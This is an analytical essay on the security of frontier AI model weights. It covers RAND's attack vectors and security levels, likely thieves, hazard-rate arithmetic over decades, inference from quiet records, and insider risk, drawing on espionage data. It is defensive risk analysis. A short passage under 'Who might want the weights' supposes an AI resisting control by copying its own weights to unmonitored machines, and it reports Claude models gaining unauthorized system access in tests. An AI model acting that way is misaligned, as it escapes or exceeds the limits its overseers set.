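# Can the yearly probability of catastrophic access to frontier model weights keep falling?

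## Model weights, the ways to reach them, and who might try

A frontier AI model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model predicts the data well. The architecture, a much smaller piece of information, specifies the order in which a chip multiplies and adds the weights. Almost everything the model can do, from translating a letter to finding a flaw in a program, depends on the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

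A model's weights are the product of all the expensive work that goes into making it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report by the research organisation RAND that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and engineering. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). These prices are old, but theft is still attractive because a model costs so much more to make than to run.

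RAND estimated that frontier models are in the range of terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it out of a building in about four and a half hours. A transfer that long is easier for the defender to notice than the theft of a document. The model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to remember.

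### Where the copies are

Developers have to keep many copies of a model's weights. Training runs across thousands of chips, and engineers save snapshots so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Once the model is ready, they copy the weights to every group of servers that answers users, often in data centres owned by cloud companies, and they keep backups. RAND counts five environments that need protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model itself. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on the highest level of protection, said in a talk (Thiergart (2025), *Security*) that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, a practice she expected to fade.

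Many of these copies are of models the public never sees. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, argues that internal models are the most worrying to lose. Some lack safeguards so that staff can test the models' capabilities, and researchers have trained others to misbehave to study the misbehaviour.

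Encryption protects weights stored on a disk, but a chip has to calculate with the actual numbers to produce each token. In ordinary operation, the system therefore decrypts the weights into the chip's memory, where an attacker who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the program inside a protected area of the chip that even the machine's administrator cannot read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, but judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Most staff don't need to read the weights and can do their work through a narrow interface that passes questions in and answers out.

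### Three kinds of access

Exfiltration means moving the weights out of the developer's systems without permission. The original stays where it was, so the developer may not notice the loss. No one can recall or disable the stolen copy, because it runs on the thief's machines and can be duplicated perfectly at almost no cost. This has already happened on a small scale. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, pointing to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

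A thief who copies a model's weights can escape the developer's safeguards. Filters on questions and answers, account checks and monitoring for suspicious use all run on the developer's servers, so they aren't copied with the weights. Other safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing to help with weapons, are in the weights, but a thief can remove them with a little further training. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, made both points to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, and concluded that almost nothing would stop a thief from abusing the model. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 just has more filters around it, so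 anyone who stole its weights would also have Mythos 5.

An attacker can also use a model without permission, through a stolen key or a false account, instead of stealing its weights. In a cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in this way, through proxies and shared subscriptions. The purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. This kind of access leaves traces in the developer's logs, and the developer can end it, as Anthropic did when outsiders reached its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Until it ends, access to an internal version without safeguards is more dangerous than access to the public product, which still has its filters.

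Finally, someone authorized to use a model may use it for an unapproved purpose, and alarms for break-ins won't detect this because the person already has access. Employees who test versions without safeguards could do this, and so could outside specialists to whom a company gives a more permissive model. For example, OpenAI offers vetted security professionals a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

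From here on, "catastrophic access" means that someone able and willing to cause mass harm with a model possesses its weights without authorisation, or uses the model without authorisation or restrictions. This includes an employee who secretly uses an unrestricted model to work on a weapon, because the company authorised the access but not the use. It excludes a customer who uses a clever prompt to get one bad answer from the public version.

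### RAND's map of attacks, attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched records of real intrusions. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Old flaws in software that nobody updated; zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) |
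| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords, using exposed keys |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in the login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings; a second, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampered machine-learning software; model extraction; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching machines with no internet link; reading a chip's power use or emissions; wiretaps |
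| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing an agent as a job candidate |

Strong defenses on one route to the weights do not make up for weak defenses on another. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup.

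RAND then sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, based on what a single operation can draw on. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. A system reaches one of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, if it can withstand attackers in the matching class. RAND also described a benchmark system for each level, but cautioned that these were rough guides, not certification standards.

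| Attackers | What the matching level should withstand | Measures that first appear at that level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1: amateur attempts | Login with a second factor, access logs |
| OC2: professional hackers, and capable groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2: most opportunistic professional efforts | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside reviews |
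| OC3: major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4: leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4: most of their standard operations | Hardware caps on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
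| OC5: the few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: plausibly, most of those operations | Complete network isolation, formally verified hardware, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals can overlook whole categories of attack. RAND's claims for the security levels also get weaker towards the top. An SL1 system can "likely" stop amateurs, while RAND says only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system stops most top-priority operations. RAND added that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

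The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels therefore rest on informed judgement, with little public evidence to test them, because the most advanced attacks seldom come to light. The scale is still widely used. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets its security recommendations in RAND levels, as noted in AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that tracks developers' commitments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level into a working standard.

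### Where the leading developers stand

The latest public assessment dates from 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said neither was fully at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

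That objection matters more for the exact rating than for the conclusion that a capable state could probably get in, because Anthropic had conceded that point in August. According to ai.rud.is, the company's risk report describes protections against criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but puts sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-days out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard needed to stop those attackers.

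Progress up the scale has been slow. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind. In 2026 Attack Surface AI put them at roughly SL3. These are informal estimates by different people, but together they suggest a gain of at most one level in about a year and a half. Some weaknesses may also be hard to fix later. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a co-author of an outside review who feared that dozens of sites might be impossible to refit for the security they will need.

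A developer's security level can also fall while its defenses stay the same, because the level describes what attacks a system can withstand, and attackers improve. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. RAND's estimates of what each class of attacker could do are from 2024, before a small team could pay for that kind of help.

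### Who might want the weights

Some obvious motives for stealing weights are weak. The security writer Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would struggle to make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs and could undercut the price. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts this if freely downloadable models are only months behind. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained them. Training methods are a separate target, and RAND has since drawn up a parallel framework for protecting them.

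A state has better reasons to steal a model. It could use the model for surveillance, weapons work or hacking, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. An unreleased model may be worth even more if it speeds up AI research, because a country that was behind could use it to develop its own next model. Terrorists would want help with a biological or chemical weapon. An activist might publish the weights on principle. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this because exposure would harm its diplomatic relations.

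An AI system that resisted its developer's control might also steal its own weights by copying them to machines where nobody monitors it. It is uncertain whether any current model would try, but current models have some of the necessary skill. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run without their usual hacking safeguards.

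Only some of these uses would be catastrophic. Industrial espionage, for example, costs the victim a lot of money but doesn't kill anyone. The clearest dangers are a biological attack, a cyberattack on the systems that keep a country running, and a model at large that nobody can shut down. The states most able to steal weights have reasons to avoid mass death, and the groups that want mass death are mostly poor at stealing. That is a real reason to worry less, but I would not rely on it heavily.

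A state that takes a model for economic or military advantage creates another copy that can leak or change hands, and the original developer cannot inspect the security around it. Someone who published the weights on principle would give them to everyone at once.

How long a stolen model stays valuable also depends on the thief's motive. For a country in a technological race, it loses value as newer models appear. Nevo was more worried about abuse, and a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. The incentive to steal may be growing. According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's risk report, stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make the other routes to an unrestricted model harder, which makes theft comparatively more attractive.

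### A risk per year, over decades

A security level describes one developer's defences at one moment. The long-term question concerns the yearly risk, or hazard rate, which is the probability that catastrophic access happens this year, given that it has not happened before. This risk covers all frontier developers, because one company reaching SL5 does not prevent the theft of an equally dangerous model from a competitor still at SL2. It also covers models that do not exist yet. The cumulative risk is the probability that catastrophic access happens at least once over a stated span of years. Even a small yearly risk, if it never shrinks, makes catastrophic access almost certain over a long enough span.

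RAND's feasibility scores don't provide that number because they rate a single operation, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a defence that stops most of them may still fail within the year.

Catastrophic access to model weights can happen in several ways. People with legitimate access can steal or misuse a model, and AI agents now have some of that access too. Keys and passwords leak. Software contains flaws, which AI is helping both attackers and defenders find. Institutions that start out careful can grow lax as budgets shrink and years pass without an incident. Better hardware, encryption and outside inspection can reduce these risks, but two others are outside any one developer's control. The number of models worth stealing keeps growing, and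 rivals may develop the same abilities without stealing anything.

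## What it takes for yearly risk to keep falling

If the yearly risk of catastrophic access stays at 1%, the chance of getting through the first year safely is 99%. The chance of getting through fifty years safely is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the cumulative risk is about 40%. This is lower than the 50% you would get by adding up the yearly risks, because each year's risk applies only if catastrophic access hasn't already occurred.

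The same rule works when the risk changes over time. If h_t is the risk in year t, the chance that no catastrophic access happens in T years (the survival probability) is

S(T) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T) ≈ exp(−(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T))

The approximation works because 1 − h is close to exp(−h) when h is small, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So cumulative risk depends almost entirely on the sum of the yearly risks. A sum of 0.5 means a cumulative risk of about 40%, whatever order the years come in.

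### Four paths over fifty years

| Yearly risk | Sum over 50 years | Chance within 50 years | Chance ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 0.50 | 40% | Certain |
| 2%, constant | 1.00 | 64% | Certain |
| 2%, halving every ten years | 0.29 | 25% | 26% |
| 2% divided by the number of the year | 0.09 | Just under 9% | Certain |

If the risk halves every ten years, each year's risk is about 6.7% smaller than the last, and the yearly risks never add up to more than about 0.3. Nearly all of that total comes from the first fifty years.

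In the last row the risk is 2% in the first year, 1% in the second, 0.67% in the third and so on. It approaches zero, but so slowly that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which makes catastrophic access certain eventually. However, the cumulative risk takes about 1.8 million years to reach 26%. Anyone planning for decades should prefer this path to the halving one because its cumulative risk over that period is lower, even though only the halving path offers a chance that catastrophic access never happens.

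To keep the cumulative risk over fifty years below 10%, the yearly risks must sum to less than about 0.105, an average of 0.21% a year. Five years at 2% would bring a developer's total to about 0.10, almost the limit for all fifty years.

This is also why early reductions lower cumulative risk more than late ones, a point that *Survivorship curves and existential risk* makes about dangers to humanity as a whole. Cutting a 2% yearly risk to 1% immediately leaves a cumulative risk of 40% over fifty years, while making the same cut after 25 years leaves 53%. The essay also covers one-off dangers, which it calls transition risks. A rushed move of the weights to new data centres might be an example. A one-off event with a 5% chance of disaster adds about as much to cumulative risk as five years at 1%, and its timing doesn't matter unless waiting changes the odds.

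### Channels and floors

The yearly risk comes through several channels, such as people, keys and software flaws. Each channel contributes roughly

targets × serious attempts per target per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

and the yearly risk is roughly the sum over all channels, as long as that sum is small. If 20 companies and sites hold weights worth stealing, each faces a serious attempt to bribe or plant an employee every two years, and one such attempt in a thousand succeeds, people contribute 1% a year.

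Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break down AI-assisted attacks in much the same way in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage done. Because data are scarce, they ask experts for ranges and run many simulations, which gives a spread of results instead of one falsely precise figure. For model weights, counting targets is more useful than counting attackers because the number of targets is growing. Damage can be left out because the definition of catastrophic access already covers it.

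Because the terms are multiplied, if the number of targets doubles, the chance of success has to halve to keep the risk the same. Aviation has the same problem at a much lower level of risk. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that a failure which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, that rate would allow a disaster about every eleven years.

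The risk from each channel also falls at a different speed, and over time the slowest-falling channel makes up most of the remaining risk. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the risk from software flaws halves every five years, the risk from people halves every twenty, and a further risk of 0.2% a year stays constant.

| | Now | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
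| Software flaws | 1.2% | 0.30% | 0.08% | 0.001% |
| People | 0.6% | 0.42% | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Unchanging remainder | 0.2% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Total yearly risk | 2.0% | 0.92% | 0.58% | 0.31% |

Software causes most of the risk at the start and almost none of it at the end. People contribute the most over the full fifty years, although they account for less than a third of the risk at first. The cumulative risk is about 29%, and would still be about 22% if someone removed every software flaw on the first day.

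A risk floor is the part of the yearly risk that a given measure cannot reduce, no matter how much it is strengthened. For example, a rule that two people must approve each transfer does not stop two approvers who conspire. A floor of 0.2% a year by itself adds up to a risk of nearly 10% over fifty years. Only a different kind of measure can lower the floor, and that measure will have a floor of its own. A long decline therefore requires a series of new measures, each aimed at the risk that the earlier ones left.

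Adding layers of the same defence reduces risk by less than multiplying their failure rates would give. Two layers that each fail one time in a hundred would fail together one time in ten thousand if their failures were independent. But a single event can defeat both layers, and such common-cause failures make the true rate far higher.

Layers can also fail without anyone noticing. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes a machine that runs as long as either of two parts works. One part fails at a rate of 10% a year and the other at 5%, and nobody replaces a broken part. At first the machine is very reliable, because both parts would have to fail for it to stop. Over time, it becomes more likely that one part has already failed. After about 14 years, a machine that is still running has a higher yearly risk of failure than the better part would have alone. The same can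 happen to the four or eight independent layers in RAND's top security levels if nobody checks that each still works.

### Existential security

The idea that a long future requires risk to keep falling comes from work on human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used the term "existential security" for a state in which the total risk of existential catastrophe across all time is low. An existential catastrophe is extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A constant risk of 1% per century would not achieve this security, because a catastrophe would occur after about 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be above 90%.

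*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the general form of this condition. It plots the hazard rate over time and calls the area under the curve cumulative risk, which is the continuous version of the sum above. (Elsewhere in this account, cumulative risk means the probability itself.) The chance of surviving forever is exp(−area), which is above zero only if the area is finite, so catastrophe is inevitable unless the hazard rate falls towards zero.

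The yearly risk must also fall fast enough, as one of their examples shows. They let the danger from technology grow as (1 + t)^k, where t is time, and let protective measures shrink the risk by a factor of (1 + t)^2. The yearly risk is then proportional to (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is below 1, the area under the risk curve is finite and humanity may survive. If k is 1.5, the risk still falls towards zero, but the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain. For weights, the growing term could stand for the number of targets and attempts, and the shrinking term for the chance that an attempt succeeds. Security could improve and the yearly risk could fall every year while the area still grew without limit.

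This condition is less strict for catastrophic access to weights than for extinction. Most people would probably survive catastrophic access, it could happen more than once, and governments could respond after the first time. The relevant period is also decades rather than all of time, so a constant yearly risk would be acceptable if it were small enough. At 0.02% a year, the cumulative risk over fifty years would be about 1%.

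Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the risk could fall. They imagine a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk, for example by banning dangerous processes or paying to detect pandemics. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and protecting their lives is worth more. A rational planner therefore spends more on safety, and the risk can rise at first and later fall, even if new technology would always increase it under a fixed policy. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

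In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He argues that if new technology causes today's danger, even newer technology should increase it, unless people soon learn to manage it.

He considers three reasons for thinking they will. One is that humanity will become wiser, which he finds too vague and too weak. A single world government, for example, would look after at most about twenty times as many people as a large country's government does. It would therefore care more about survival, but the decline in question needs a change many times larger. Another reason is that humanity will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand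 for the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

Thorstad thinks the economic argument is the best of the three. His objections were to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption caused the risk. He argued that people who worry about extinction mostly blame technology rather than consumption, and that some safety technology is dangerous because, for example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. He also argued that countries tend to spend too little on safety that benefits everyone, since each would rather leave the cost to the others.

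Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their newer model is robust to his criticism. It does deal with the point about consumption, because technology now raises the risk directly, but it deals less well with the point about countries, because it has one planner acting for everyone. The same objection applies to AI companies. A company with more to lose will buy more security, but most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people, so the company has too little reason to prevent the theft.

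Mathers (2025) asked online, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, whether anyone had properly answered Thorstad. Trammell replied that others had refuted every important argument before Thorstad made it, but his detailed example concerned a different paper. On falling risk, he said only that he had emailed an objection and that Thorstad had been too busy to consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed to an earlier reply by Carl Shulman. Much of the thread was about asteroid monitoring, which one participant considered an unusually easy case, partly because asteroids do not try to evade the people watching them. Any comparison between weight security and aviation needs caution for a similar reason, since thieves evade monitoring and look for the weakest target, while aviation hazards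 are not deliberate attacks.

Thorstad reasonably demands that anyone who expects the yearly risk to fall for decades be able to name what will push it down for each channel. But he leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period.

### A guess about SL5

These formulas apply to at least one public guess. In an online forum discussion about AI that speeds up AI research, a commenter, apparently Greenblatt, defined security that could withstand a state as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. He thought this roughly matched SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

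If such an effort has a 10 to 20% chance of succeeding in two years, the yearly risk is between 5% (1 − √0.9) and 11% (1 − √0.8). If the effort continues for twenty years, or ten such periods, the cumulative risk is between 65% (1 − 0.9^10) and 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Keeping the cumulative risk below 10% would require cutting the chance of success in each two-year period to about 1%.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the effort never stops. RAND describes an operation of this kind as comparable to a thousand experts spending years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state might do that only occasionally. Two such efforts in twenty years, each lasting two years, would have a 19 to 36% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also treats the periods as independent, although attackers learn from failure and defenders improve. It covers only one attacker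 and one target, while the yearly risk includes all attackers and targets.

Another participant, jbash, who said they had worked in formal security, objected that even the 80% was unachievable. If stealing the weights were among the top three priorities of the entire Chinese state, jbash wrote, only not creating the model would give that much protection for two years. The participant who had made the estimate replied that he had meant the top three cyberattacks of the year, which would be a smaller effort. Jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use for that long, and said RAND's list left out several standard spying techniques.

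Jbash also doubted that any company would adopt the measures in full, particularly complete network isolation and strict control of suppliers. In jbash's experience, when organisations were told that only one approach would give them the security they wanted, they usually refused it, built something much weaker and called it equivalent.

Neither side had data, and the 80 to 90% is the level of protection its author wanted, not a measurement. Still, the arithmetic shows that even if SL5 provides that much protection, a determined state that keeps trying will probably succeed within a couple of decades.

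### Why a quiet record proves little

Ten years without a known catastrophe would not by themselves show that the yearly risk is tiny. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a standard way to limit what can be concluded from such a record, the rule of three. If something has not happened in n trials, its chance per trial could still be as high as about 3/n. A hospital that has treated 100 patients under a new policy without a cardiac arrest can rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a smaller one.

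The 3 comes from finding the yearly risk h at which n quiet years in a row would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − h)^n = 0.05 gives h ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation works when n is 30 or more. For ten quiet years, the exact upper limit on yearly risk is 26%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 quiet years.

Counting each developer separately does not lower the upper limit on the theft rate for the whole field. Ten developers with five quiet years each make 50 developer-years, which is consistent with up to about 0.06 thefts per developer per year (3 divided by 50). Across ten developers, that is 0.6 thefts a year, the same limit we get by dividing 3 by the field's five quiet years.

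As a best guess rather than an upper limit, Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n) after n years without an incident, which is 4% for ten years. An older formula, by the mathematician Laplace, first treats every possible risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely and gives 1/(n + 2), or about 8%. Quigley and colleagues also warn that combining several upper limits compounds the pessimism, so adding up the limits for people, keys and software will overstate the total.

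So the same ten years can support a yearly risk of 4%, 8% or anything up to 26%, depending on the method. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything else that is known, because formulas that assume no prior knowledge can conflict, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative." For model weights, what else is known includes how often hired testers break in and how often states have stolen comparable secrets.

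All these formulas assume that someone would notice the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging whether treatments are safe, tells reviewers who find no reported harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, burglary must at least be rare, but if only 10% of them respond and report none, that is much weaker evidence.

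Thefts of weights can also go unnoticed. If only a quarter of them were discovered, thirty years without a known theft would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.4 thefts a year, rather than 0.1. Catastrophic access begins when a thief gets the weights, which might be years before the thief does any visible harm.

Even a decline in known thefts might not mean that anyone had become safer. Vaupel and Yashin imagine a population in which 80% of members have a constant yearly risk of 6% and the other 20% have a constant risk of 1%. The higher-risk members drop out faster, so the average risk among those who remain falls from 5% at the start to about 3.7% after 25 years and 2.2% after 50, although nobody's own risk has changed. They suggest the same effect may explain why released prisoners seem less likely to reoffend as time passes. Perhaps those who have not reformed return to prison early,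 leaving mostly those who have.

The same illusion has appeared in real data. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how the statistician Proschan studied the times between failures on several aircraft. Each plane's failures fitted a constant rate, but the rate differed from plane to plane, so the failure rate appeared to fall when he pooled the data.

Careless AI developers would probably have their weights stolen first. The yearly rate of theft among companies that had never had one would then fall, even if none of them had improved their security. New companies with weak security could push the rate for the whole field back up at any time.

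Uncertainty about the size of a single risk can produce the same pattern. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) considers a constant risk of unknown size. Each year without a catastrophe makes the higher values less likely, so a sensible observer's estimate keeps falling, eventually in proportion to 1/t, while the true risk stays the same. The estimate can fall even if the true risk is slowly rising. If the true risk has a floor above zero, the estimate eventually stops falling.

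Researchers can tell a real decline from an apparent one only if they follow the same organisations over time, know how well those organisations detect intrusions, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Thefts of frontier weights are too rare to study this way. Insider crimes, leaked passwords and software flaws are common enough, so they are a better guide to how each channel behaves than the short history of frontier AI.

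## Employees, contractors and AI agents with access

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the systems that hold or run the weights, whether an employee, a contractor or an AI agent. Suppose that N people have such access and that each has a chance p per year of betraying the developer or giving in to coercion. If they act independently, the chance that all of them stay loyal for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk is

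1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming disloyal in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 9.5% per year. Over ten years it is 63%, even though any one of these people would almost certainly stay loyal for a whole career.

A developer can lower this risk by giving fewer people access or by vetting them better, which lowers p.

| People with access | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 20,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
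|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

When the yearly risk is small, it is close to N × p, where N is the number of people with access and p is the chance that any one of them misuses it that year. Revoking access for nine in ten people therefore lowers the risk as much as making everyone ten times as trustworthy. It is also easier to verify, because a company can count the accounts with access to the weights, but p is too small to measure. By the rule of three, 1,000 employees would have to stay loyal for thirty years before the company could rule out a p much above 1 in 10,000.

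However, the people who lose access first are usually those who had the least. Suppose 100 administrators each have a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing catastrophic access, and 900 other employees each have a 1 in 18,000 chance. Each group then contributes about 5% a year. Removing access from all 900 employees would cut the number of people with access by 90% but only halve the risk.

### Americans who spied

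The longest record of insider betrayal comes from PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department founded in 1986 after learning that Navy radioman John Walker had been betraying secrets for 20 years. The centre's latest study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), used press reports, books and case histories to compare 209 Americans. Courts had convicted most of them of espionage or related crimes, and there was clear evidence against the rest. Herbig grouped all 209 by the year their offences began.

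| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Intercepted before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Aged 40 or over at the start | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Money as the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause as the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |

Part of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, is an artifact of the data. The study ends in 2015, so it could not record a five-year career for anyone who started in 2012. It also omits anyone who started in 2000 and has never come under suspicion. Investigators have had decades longer to find the people who started in the 1950s, and some early spies came to light only after 2008.

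Catching spies sooner also helps less when the secret is a file of weights, because a thief needs to copy the model only once, whereas a spy like Walker does more damage every year. The share of people caught before they pass anything on is therefore more relevant, and about three-quarters of the 209 passed something on.

The ages in the table suggest a limit to vetting. In the latest group, half were at least 40 when they began spying, and a background check at hiring cannot detect a debt or a grudge that develops ten years later. Disgruntlement, which Herbig defines as resentment of how people were treated, usually at work, was the third most common motive. Good pay might not remove the temptation either. Only four of the 209 became millionaires by spying. A government might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, so a buyer could easily offer an insider more than any of them earned.

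Herbig's figures also show why reducing N might help less than the formula predicts. In the latest group, 39 people volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 11, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16. If fewer people had access, there would probably be fewer volunteers and fewer people for friends or relatives to recruit. But an intelligence service could approach a smaller staff just as often. If cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 reduced the other cases tenfold but left the number recruited by intelligence services unchanged, the risk would fall by about two-thirds rather than nine-tenths. The real reduction is probably somewhere in between, because a smaller staff is easier to watch and gives recruiters fewer vulnerable people to choose from.

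p is harder to estimate from this record. The study found about three new spies a year, so if three million Americans held security clearances in a typical year, p would be about one in a million. The true rate must be higher, because the study includes only known cases. Most people with clearances also know nothing that a foreign government badly wants, whereas a state might consider approaching everyone who can access the weights of the world's most capable model.

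Nuclear material is a closer comparison in that it is rare, dangerous and heavily guarded. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material for which the circumstances are known. They suspect insiders in the remaining cases too, because no one noticed that the material was missing. They also report that insiders commit a large share of thefts from other heavily guarded sites.

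When walls and alarms stop most outsiders from stealing nuclear material, the thefts that still succeed tend to have help from inside, even if nuclear workers are rarely disloyal. The share of model weight thefts that involve insiders should likewise grow as other defences improve, although it may never reach 100%, because outsiders can attack a computer network from another continent.

### Two-person control

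Many organisations require two people to approve a sensitive action, such as copying the weights to a new machine. How much this helps depends on whether disloyal insiders find each other. The table below again assumes a yearly p of 1 in 10,000.

| | 1,000 people with access | 100 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| One disloyal person is enough | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Two are needed, and they turn independently in the same year | 0.47% | 0.005% |
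| Two are needed, and the first wins over a colleague one time in five | 1.9% | 0.2% |

If people become disloyal independently, two-person control divides the risk by 20 in the larger group and by 200 in the smaller one. If the first disloyal person can sometimes recruit a colleague, two-person control divides the risk by only five, whatever the group's size.

The evidence favours the more pessimistic assumption. In Herbig's study, 87 people were recruited rather than volunteering, 30 of them by friends or relatives. One recruiter can also run several insiders. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who supplied information to a Chinese official, paid his neighbour James Fondren for "opinion papers" that drew on classified material. Fondren was by then deputy director of a US Pacific Command office in Washington. Kuo also befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, and paid for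 his gambling. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan. If two such people had to approve the same transfer, their recruiter could coordinate them without either knowing about the other.

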